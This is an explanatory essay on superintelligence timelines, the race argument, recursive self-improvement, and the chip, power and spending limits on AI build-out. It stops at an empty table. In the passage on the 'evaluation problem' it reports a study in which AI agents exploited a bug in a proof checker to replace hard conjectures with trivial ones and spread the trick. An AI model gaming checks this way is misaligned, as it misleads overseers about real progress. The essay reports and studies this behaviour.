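# Superintelligence within a decade: whether it can be built, and whether competition makes it unstoppable

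## What is claimed about superintelligence and the race to build it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work. Nobody has built one, but several of the leading AI companies think they could within about ten years. People often add that no one can stop it from being built, because if any one company or country gave up, a rival would carry on. This second claim needs much more support than the first.

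### Superintelligence and AGI

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he applied the word to any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that people care about. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) had defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. Both definitions require breadth, so AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, does not qualify.

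Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. The term refers to an AI system about as capable as a skilled human across most cognitive work, though people use it loosely. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the term's popularity makes researchers seem to agree when they differ on what AGI is and why anyone should want it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

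*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, tries to define the distance between AGI and superintelligence. It defines AGI as the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence has to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and be at least ten times faster. That is a much harder test than Bostrom's, which compared the machine with individual brains. He refused to count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences because they do many things worse than one person does, such as holding a real-time conversation. A system that matched human experts at everything but surpassed them at nothing would fall between AGI and superintelligence. A predicted date for superintelligence therefore means little unless we know which definition the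 forecaster is using.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Making one takes compute (calculation, and the chips that supply it), data and research. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other material. In pre-training, they run this through a neural network, a web of simple calculating units with adjustable connections, and the training algorithm changes the strength of those connections whenever the model makes a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, says this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and reward it for good outputs, such as a correct proof or a program that runs. They then connect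 it to tools, such as a web browser, so that it can carry out tasks. The review estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and to letting models calculate for longer when they answer, and less to model size.

Research matters because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year compute per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending grows about 2.5 times, and the compute needed to reach a given performance falls to about a third. The product, 1.5 × 2.5 × 3, is a little over 11, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute". Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. Much of the confidence that superintelligence is near rests on arithmetic like this, which leaves out how much capability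 the extra compute adds. If each equal gain in capability takes exponentially more compute than the last, even tenfold annual growth yields only steady progress.

Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the AI frontier in the United States is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building their own models. The Chinese field is more crowded. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad, while Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei are among the larger companies with their own model families. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a competitive model in June 2026, trained entirely on Chinese chips.

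### Where the claim comes from

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass every human intellectual activity could design better machines, setting off a runaway "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) made most of the present claim in a symposium paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," he wrote, adding that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also reported how little anyone knew about the computing power needed to match a human brain. At a workshop in 1992, some participants thought the largest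 computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, most expected parity in ten to forty years, and a few suspected that the machines fell short by a factor of as much as ten billion.

Vinge accepted that superhuman machines might prove impossible, but not that people might decide against building them. Even if every government understood the threat and lived "in deadly fear of it", he argued, progress would continue. Each advance in automation offered such a compelling competitive advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", that outlawing such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". On this view, whoever abstains loses something at every stage, long before superintelligence is close. Vinge applied the same reasoning to safety, arguing that a machine under strict rules would be less able than an unrestricted one, so human competition would favour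 the more dangerous design.

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion more tentatively in 1998. He saw no natural stopping point on the way to superintelligence and thought people would probably build it even without a guarantee that it would never harm them. He attributed this partly to rivalry, but also to curiosity, ideology, short-term profit, and the possibility that some people would not mind machines gradually displacing humans. In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at under 50%.

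The claim entered corporate policy with OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short statement published that May by three of the company's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI's official blog had used the word "superintelligence" on only two occasions in its first eight years, both in 2023, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023). Altman and his co-authors called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. That level is well below what Genewein and colleagues (2026) require for superintelligence. They call human-level AGI a "concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organisations, but give no date for superintelligence.

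The OpenAI founders were firmer about whether superintelligence could be stopped. They argued that its benefits were tremendous, the cost of building it fell every year, the number of actors building it was growing rapidly, and it was inherently part of the technological path. Preventing it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. They concluded that "we have to get it right".

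Yet the same statement contains proposals that don't fit easily with this verdict. One is an agreement to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. Another is an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would inspect every project above a threshold of capability or compute and restrict what it could deploy. The founders thought that tracking compute and energy use could make this workable. But an authority able to find and inspect every large project would already have much of what it needs to enforce a halt. The main difference is that a halt has to reach smaller and smaller projects as building gets cheaper.

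### The argument in five steps

Vinge and the OpenAI founders argued informally, so the following is a rough reconstruction of their reasoning, with the missing steps filled in.

1. Someone could build superintelligence within about a decade.
2. Several actors could build it.
3. The first to build it would gain a large advantage over the others.
4. So each actor does better by racing than by stopping.
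5. So nobody can stop its development.

Each step can fail even if everything before it holds.

Genewein and colleagues consider it equally possible that progress will keep accelerating and that the current approach will reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. Earlier predictions have a mixed record. Good expected his machine within the twentieth century, and it was not built, while Vinge's window has four years left. Genewein and colleagues also list feats of AI systems, including a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, with draft repairs. Such feats make a ten-year horizon much harder to dismiss than it was in 2023, but they do not establish the breadth that the definition of superintelligence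 requires.

Even if the date is right, only one company or country may have the chips, money and know-how. The evidence from today's models is mixed. A follower can acquire advanced abilities cheaply through distillation, or training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. But distillation requires the stronger model to exist already, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot use it directly to advance the state of the art. There could therefore be dozens of capable followers but very few possible leaders. If there were only one possible leader, the fear that a rival would get there first would have no basis, and a halt would need the consent or restraint of only one actor.

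If several developers could build superintelligence, the advantage of being first (step 3) might be small, because the others might catch up within months, for example through distillation. The first builder might also be unable to control the machine. Good called his machine the last invention humanity need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control. Vinge thought it would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. If either condition of control fails, the first builder does not gain the advantage.

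A large advantage for the winner is not enough to make racing worthwhile, because the value of the prize must be weighed against the chance of disaster on the way to it, and haste can raise that chance. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that going fast "is not clearly good, even selfishly", so the situation is not clearly an arms race. She concedes that this sounds odd when the companies say they are racing and plainly are going fast, like pointing at chess champions in the middle of a game and denying that there is a tournament. But the competitors' behaviour shows what they believe about the prize, and they could be wrong.

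The last inference is the weakest. If each actor, deciding alone, does better by racing, then no actor will stop alone. Whether they could stop together depends on whether they can make an agreement, check that it is kept and punish those who break it. Fishing boats face a similar problem, since each gains by catching more whatever the others do, yet governments set quotas, with varying success. Vinge's strongest claim has the same weakness. If all the world's governments fear superintelligence and forbid it, the "someone else" who gets there first has to be a government that cheats or a group that hides. In 1993 one could imagine such a group working with a few good computers, but a project that needs a hundred thousand specialised chips is harder to hide.

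The best reply is that falling costs could make a ban harder to enforce. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost roughly a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If the cost of building a dangerous system fell at a similar rate, enforcing a ban would at first require monitoring only a few giant data centres, but eventually almost everyone, which is the surveillance regime of the OpenAI statement. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban, but a weaker one to a delay of some years. A halt could also slow the chip manufacturing and AI research that drive the cost down.

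One can therefore accept that someone could build superintelligence by the mid-2030s and still deny that its development is unstoppable, because people don't have to build everything they can. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that people who expected a disastrous machine kept planning to build a better one sooner. She thought they gave too little attention to the more obvious option of preventing such machines from being built at all, at least while nobody knew how dangerous they were.

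Development might also prove very hard to stop even if racing made no sense, since the other motives that Bostrom listed in 1998 would remain. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) adds another motive that doesn't depend on rivals. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and finds that for people alive now even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Bostrom also treats the timing as a choice. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, though this advice is useful only to someone who is able to pause.

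### Companies racing and states racing

"If we don't, someone else will" leaves open who "we" are. Grace observed in an essay for Time that the word usually means researchers in the West, but sometimes a particular lab or company, while the reckless competitor may be a lab in China. News coverage also shifts between countries and companies. The headline of Chow (2026), *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, names two countries, but the text just below it describes a race between Anthropic and the Chinese developers trying to close the gap. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) describes a contest between the states themselves that extends from frontier models to data centres and power grids.

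The distinction matters because the two races have to be slowed in different ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for customers, investors and staff under one national government, so a law could slow all three at once without any of them losing ground to the others. Gul describes the Chinese companies as competing as ferociously with one another as with foreign rivals, and they too answer to a single government. No government has authority over both the United States and China. Slowing a race between them takes either an agreement that each side can verify the other is keeping, or a decision by one side that it is better off going slower whatever the other does.

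The United States and China may not be pursuing the same goal. According to Gul, American companies make long-shot attempts at AGI, while China focuses more on practical applications and on spreading the technology through its economy. An American company that cites China as its reason for not slowing down may have a nearby American company as its closest competitor.

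## How AI could speed up its own development

Superintelligence within ten years looks far more plausible if AI systems can do much of the work of building it. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. In Good's intelligence explosion, the machine designed better machines without human help. People at AI companies now use "recursive self-improvement" more loosely, for anything from that full automation to programmers getting their code written faster. An executive's announcement that recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore be true but give little evidence of how close superintelligence is.

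### The feedback loop

An AI company uses its AI systems for research tasks, such as coding a new training method, trying it on a small model and analysing the results. Some of this research yields more efficient algorithms, which let the company train a more capable model or run more copies of its existing one on the same chips. The company then has better or more AI systems to look for the next improvement.

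Each turn of this loop involves many separate tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), getting a single improvement into a model requires researchers to design it, write tests to judge it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and fit it into a main training run. A failure in any of these tasks can hold up all the others. AI that does half of them very well and the rest poorly may therefore speed up the whole process only a little.

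Genewein and colleagues point out that, besides improving code, AI systems can speed up AI development by producing data from which their successors can learn. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself and training on the results, while its basic design stayed the same. Groups of AI agents might also specialise, as people do, and spend the resources they save on more agents and further specialisation. It is unclear how much specialisation would help AI, because today's agents are mostly copies of one generalist and gain mainly from working in parallel.

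AI has contributed to its own development in limited ways for years. Engineers have long used software to search for better network designs and to help lay out chips, and DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose and test programs, some of which contain new algorithms. In all these cases, people choose the problem and decide what to do with the answer. Whether an intelligence explosion could occur depends on what would happen if AI could do both without them.

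### A simple model

Forecasters often use a model with two quantities. S is the level of AI software, measured by how much performance it gets from a given stock of chips, and E is the total research effort put into improving it so far. The model assumes that S grows in proportion to E^r, where r measures the return to research. Each time E doubles, S doubles r times. Once AI does all the research, the effort per month is proportional to S, because software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research.

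Improvements get harder to find, so each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But each doubling also makes the AI researchers twice as productive, so the next one takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long. The doublings therefore speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. That is slightly faster than the present pace. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given performance falls to a third each year, which implies a doubling about every seven and a half months.

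| r | Each doubling takes | Five doublings (32-fold) | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 59 months | 27 years |
| 1 | as long as the last | 30 months | 5 years |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times as long as the last | 21 months | 29 months |

At r = 1.4, the doublings take 6 months, then 4.9, then 4.0, then 3.3, and their total never exceeds about 33 months, however many there are. Taken literally, this means infinitely good software in under three years, which is impossible. There must be some limit to what a given set of chips can do, and r would fall as the software approached it. We can therefore use the model to predict whether an explosion would start, but not where it would end.

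The model also measures efficiency rather than intelligence. Software that is a thousand times more efficient could run a thousand times as many AI researchers, but making each of them slightly smarter might take a large gain in efficiency. The model applies only once AI does all the research. As long as people do an essential part of it, research effort does not grow in proportion to S, so the acceleration is weaker.

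### How large is r?

One can estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the research effort behind it grew. If efficiency doubled seven times while cumulative research effort doubled five times, r is 1.4. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated r at roughly 1.4 for computer vision, the recognition of objects in images, but below 1 for the chess program Stockfish. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden for the research organisation Forethought, uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. The middle value deserves little weight because the range covers everything from a feedback loop that soon fades to one that accelerates extremely fast.

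A well-known argument for a low r is that ideas get harder to find. Genewein and colleagues cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, who found that keeping up Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But in four decades of doubling every two years or so, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times. The equivalent of r for chips would be around 5, far above the threshold, even though the research got much harder. The figure can't be carried over to AI software, but it shows that declining productivity per researcher is compatible with explosive growth if the research workforce grows with its own results.

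Genewein and colleagues point out that training 18 times as many human experts takes years. A company could run about 20 times as many copies of an artificial researcher within hours if it moved chips over from other work, or within weeks if it had to install new ones. If effective compute keeps growing at its present rate, the cost of running 18 times as many copies would fall to the original level in a little over a year.

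The historical estimates of r may all be too high for a world where only the number of researchers grows. While AI companies were hiring more researchers, they were also buying far more chips for experiments. If much of the progress came from the extra experiments, the estimates overstate how much the researchers contributed.

### Whether compute would hold AI researchers back

The main objection to a software-driven explosion is that AI researchers need chips, because they learn what works by training models and looking at the results. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI, that research labour and experiments complement each other. Many artificial researchers with no more chips than before would therefore add much less than their numbers suggest, since they would mostly be waiting to run experiments.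 Genewein and colleagues agree that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed must run ever larger experiments and wait for the results.

How much this matters depends on how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Suppose that they contribute equally to progress today, and that a company multiplies its research labour by a thousand while its compute stays the same. If the two are fairly hard to substitute (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 in the standard economic formula), research goes twice as fast, and adding more labour doesn't help. If they are somewhat easier to substitute (an elasticity of about 0.83), research goes about ten times as fast, and the ceiling is 32 times. At an elasticity of 1 or more, there is no ceiling. Nobody knows the elasticity well, and a modest change in it determines whether the explosion happens.

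Davidson replied in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that better researchers can get more out of each experiment by choosing more promising ones, testing ideas on small models and stopping failures early. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. The objection is strongest if progress depends on experiments with frontier-sized models, whose computing needs don't fall because frontier models keep growing. But Davidson argued that progress in algorithms should then have slowed in recent years, as the largest models grew and companies could run fewer experiments at full scale, and he saw no sign that it had.

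In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu collected figures on research staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour and compute were highly substitutable, which would allow an intelligence explosion. When they counted experiments relative to the size of frontier models, the two were complements, which would prevent one. The data do not yet settle the question, because the answer depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones.

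Ten years of figures from four companies are thin evidence, and none of the companies had large numbers of AI systems doing research in that period, though they are beginning to now. If a company's AI labour multiplies and its progress barely changes, something other than the amount of labour must be limiting its progress.

### What the companies have measured

OpenAI's September report gives the most detailed account of that growth. Until June 2026, AI agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and researchers who ran experiments were averaging a record number.

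eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* noted that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent labour produces 3.1 times as much science. OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot, so nobody can tell how many of the extra experiments were due to the agents. The company expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

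Success rates are more informative than hours worked. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that in October agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running models. Although the two-to-four-hour success rate doubled quickly, a researcher who gets a good result less than half the time has to check everything, which reduces the time saved. The September report found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours.

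OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The simple model applies only if the work of directing the research is automated too.

Anthropic's June 2026 paper *When AI builds itself*, from its in-house Anthropic Institute, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median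 estimate was that they got about four times as much done with the newest model as they would without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal and progress can be measured automatically. In one test, it has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model as much as possible. In May 2025 it made the program about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026 about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against treating these results as speed-ups of real training, because they depend heavily on how inefficient the original program is.

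A more ambitious experiment gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed all the experiments themselves. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

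Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers picked out 129 moments in real work sessions when a colleague had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the answers. The best model from November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best model from April 2026 did so 64% of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the person had chosen well, however, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The models' judgement is improving, but it is nowhere near good enough to replace human judgement.

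### Whether human judgement is a bottleneck

Anthropic argues that Claude's weakness at choosing problems may not matter much. Major new ideas in AI, such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI is getting good at that work. Even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, each researcher could direct far more work than before.

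Amdahl's law limits this argument. Under this rule from computing, the parts of a process you haven't sped up cap the speed of the whole. If coding takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.6 times faster. This is already happening at Anthropic, where engineers now produce so much code that reviewing it has become a bottleneck.

But the same law implies that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. If AI did 95% of the work almost instantly and people did the other 5% at their usual speed, research would go 20 times faster, and ten years of progress would fit into six months. That assumes there are enough chips for the experiments, and that the remaining 5% doesn't grow when people have twenty times as many results to judge. Both assumptions are doubtful. A company could get large gains from partial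 automation without setting off an intelligence explosion.

### Is progress already faster?

AI companies disagree about how much AI is speeding up its own development. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, found in October that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI wrote most of Google's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. End-to-end measurements are the most useful kind because they cover the whole process from idea to finished model, not only the parts that AI does well.

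About seven weeks later, however, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug the next models, which is the weak sense of the term. AI can probably be a major help with many parts of the work while overall progress continues at about the same pace, though things may instead have changed quickly in those seven weeks.

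Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further than either. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The essay argues for slowing down, so he was not simply advertising his company's speed, but it gives no measurement of the acceleration to compare with Google's. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that his co-founder Jack Clark sees a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

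Outsiders have been warier. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school, who saw "a bit of navel-gazing, some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account. The companies have good data on themselves, but they also have an interest in how investors see them. None of these figures measures r, but the evidence suggests that AI has greatly sped up many research tasks and has sped up research as a whole by an unknown amount, which was too small to notice at Google in October.

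### From AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways development could continue to superintelligence if the loop, or ordinary research, produced AGI. These could all happen at once and reinforce one another. One is recursive self-improvement, which they think could accelerate rapidly, stall or do anything in between.

The most familiar way is to keep increasing compute, data and model size. More compute lets a system search through more possible solutions, but brute-force search fails at nearly everything harder than a toy problem, including chess, because the possibilities multiply too fast. The system also needs to know where to look, so a thousand times more compute might not make a single system much more intelligent. That much compute could, however, run millions of human-level systems, each many times faster than a person, and Genewein and colleagues find it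 hard to argue that this would not amount to superintelligence.

Another route to superintelligence is for many AI agents to work together as a group, much as a research institute can do what no single scientist could. AI agents could exchange information much faster than people do, and a leader could in effect talk to every member at once, so the group would need fewer layers of management. But human groups gain a lot from having members who know different things, and nobody knows whether copies of one model with different instructions would gain as much. The remaining route is a new kind of algorithm that replaces today's neural networks or the way developers train them. Genewein and colleagues think this is almost impossible to predict.

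They also list obstacles, but don't claim to know which would only slow progress and which would stop it. Developers may run out of good human-written text later this decade. Models can generate their own training material, but those trained naively on their own output tend to stagnate or get worse. The remedy is to keep only outputs that are better than the model's usual ones, which works well where a computer can identify them, as in games, proofs and programs.

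Elsewhere, developers need some other way to tell good work from bad. Genewein and colleagues regard this "evaluation problem" as one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. A loop that improves whatever the tests measure will also exploit flaws in the tests. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, which appeared to be making excellent progress. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Evaluation gets harder as systems surpass people, because human experts can no longer reliably judge whether an answer is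 right.

AI may also face an "abstraction barrier", because today's models learn mostly from concepts that people have already worked out and put into words. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on the same amount of text, but with only pre-Newtonian science in it. They think it highly improbable that the model would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If they are right, AI might become superhumanly fast and well informed within existing science long before it could found a new science. A large enough group of such systems could still outperform any human organisation, so the barrier would not rule out superintelligence.

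To keep improving, AI might have to form concepts from raw observation and test them in the physical world, where chemical and biological processes take time. Physical delays also apply to machines that improve their own hardware. A company can deploy a better algorithm across all its data centres within days, but a better chip has to be manufactured before it can be used.

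## Chips, power and money: what a rapid build-out requires

Even if AI systems take over much of the research, people still have to make the chips, house them in data centres, supply the electricity and pay for it all. A chip factory takes years to build, so this build-out limits how much compute anyone can have by the early 2030s.

### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold computing capacity equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million, up from 100,000 two years earlier, and Anthropic probably had at least a million.

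The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The supply of new chips is growing more slowly, with the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Training can grow faster than chip production for a while if the leading developers take a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of those in use at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies that start with 20% and grow a third faster than the world total would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could grow hardly any faster than the chip industry.

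Developers have also made training runs about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But a run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake it. On current trends, training runs for frontier models will reach that limit around 2027.

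### Chips and memory

Nearly all AI companies depend on one chip manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. In October it raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). Its chairman, C. C. Wei, said that supply was still far short of demand and that he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded (郑, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, 2026). TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion this year. It is building or equipping about 20 factories at once, where four or five would be normal (张, *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*).

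Those factories will not increase supply quickly. According to Focus Taiwan, Wei has said a contract chipmaker needs two to three years to build a plant and another one to two to begin mass production. A factory TSMC approves now would therefore begin mass production between late 2029 and late 2031. Until then, supply depends largely on decisions already made. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei expected new plants for its 3-nanometre chips to start volume production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half and in Japan in 2028. TSMC is also converting older production lines, which adds some capacity sooner.

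TSMC's revenue forecast gives a rough check on how fast the supply of AI chips can grow. On an earlier call, reproduced by SemiWiki, the company forecast that its AI chip revenue would grow by a little under 60% a year from 2024 to 2029. A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. If TSMC's revenue tracks what customers spend, these figures imply that new compute will grow by a factor of about 2.3 a year, close to the rate Epoch AI measures and well below the growth in training compute. According to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), TSMC said in July that AI demand was stronger than it had expected, but gave no new figure.

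A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep it busy, and advanced packaging, which joins the two into one unit. Both are scarce. TSMC said in July that it was still short of packaging capacity. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Extra processors are no use without memory and packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits how many systems can be finished.

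### Data centres and electricity

Developers can build a one-gigawatt data centre, which can draw as much power as roughly a million American homes, in about two years. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Putting up the building takes less time than building a new chip factory, and often less than getting connected to the grid.

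Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA projects about 950 in 2030, roughly 3% of world demand. The world can generate that much, but delivering a gigawatt to one place on time is harder. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA (Kauf, 2026), lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks, on a timeline that runs to six years.

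The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, while its compute grew about fourfold each year, so its chips became about a third more efficient annually. If chips in all AI data centres kept improving at that rate, three times the electricity would support about 13 times the compute after five years. Compute would then grow only 1.7 times a year, so either the IEA's projection is too low or growth in compute is about to slow sharply. The IEA thinks bottlenecks make faster growth in electricity use unlikely in the near term but sees more room for it after 2030.

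Some American developers are trying to avoid the queue for the grid by burning natural gas on site. Planned projects total 47 gigawatts, but only about a fifth had started clearing land or building when the IEA checked satellite images. A site that relies on its own generators needs 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. Demand for turbines is also rising, with orders up 70% in 2025. The IEA expects 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas to be powering data centres by 2030, which would help a few large projects more than the industry as a whole.

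Memory and advanced chips seem to limit the build-out first. TSMC's customers keep raising their orders, which they would have less reason to do if power were the main shortage everywhere. Epoch AI also reported in May that the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% this year. Electricity is already the limit at some sites, and it could become the main one overall after 2027 as new chip and memory plants open. Data-centre space is also arriving late. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were slow to deliver capacity.

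### When spending can no longer keep up

Industry can relieve all of these shortages with enough time and money, but money is limited. Suppose the compute used in training grows fourfold a year, a little slower than recently. Over ten years it would grow just over a million-fold (4^10). With better chips, performance per dollar would rise about 54-fold over the decade if it grew 1.49-fold a year. Spending would have to supply the rest, growing about 2.7-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.49), or more than 19,000-fold in total.

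OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Spending 19,000 times as much would take $950 trillion a year, about 30 times the GDP of the United States.

The limit arrives long before then. Epoch AI expects the world's capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3% of US output. The table applies the 2.7-fold growth to OpenAI's compute budget and to the industry as a whole. It holds US output constant at the roughly $33 trillion implied by Epoch's figures and assumes that training keeps a fixed share of a company's compute.

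| Year | One company, starting from $50 billion | All AI capital spending, starting from $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
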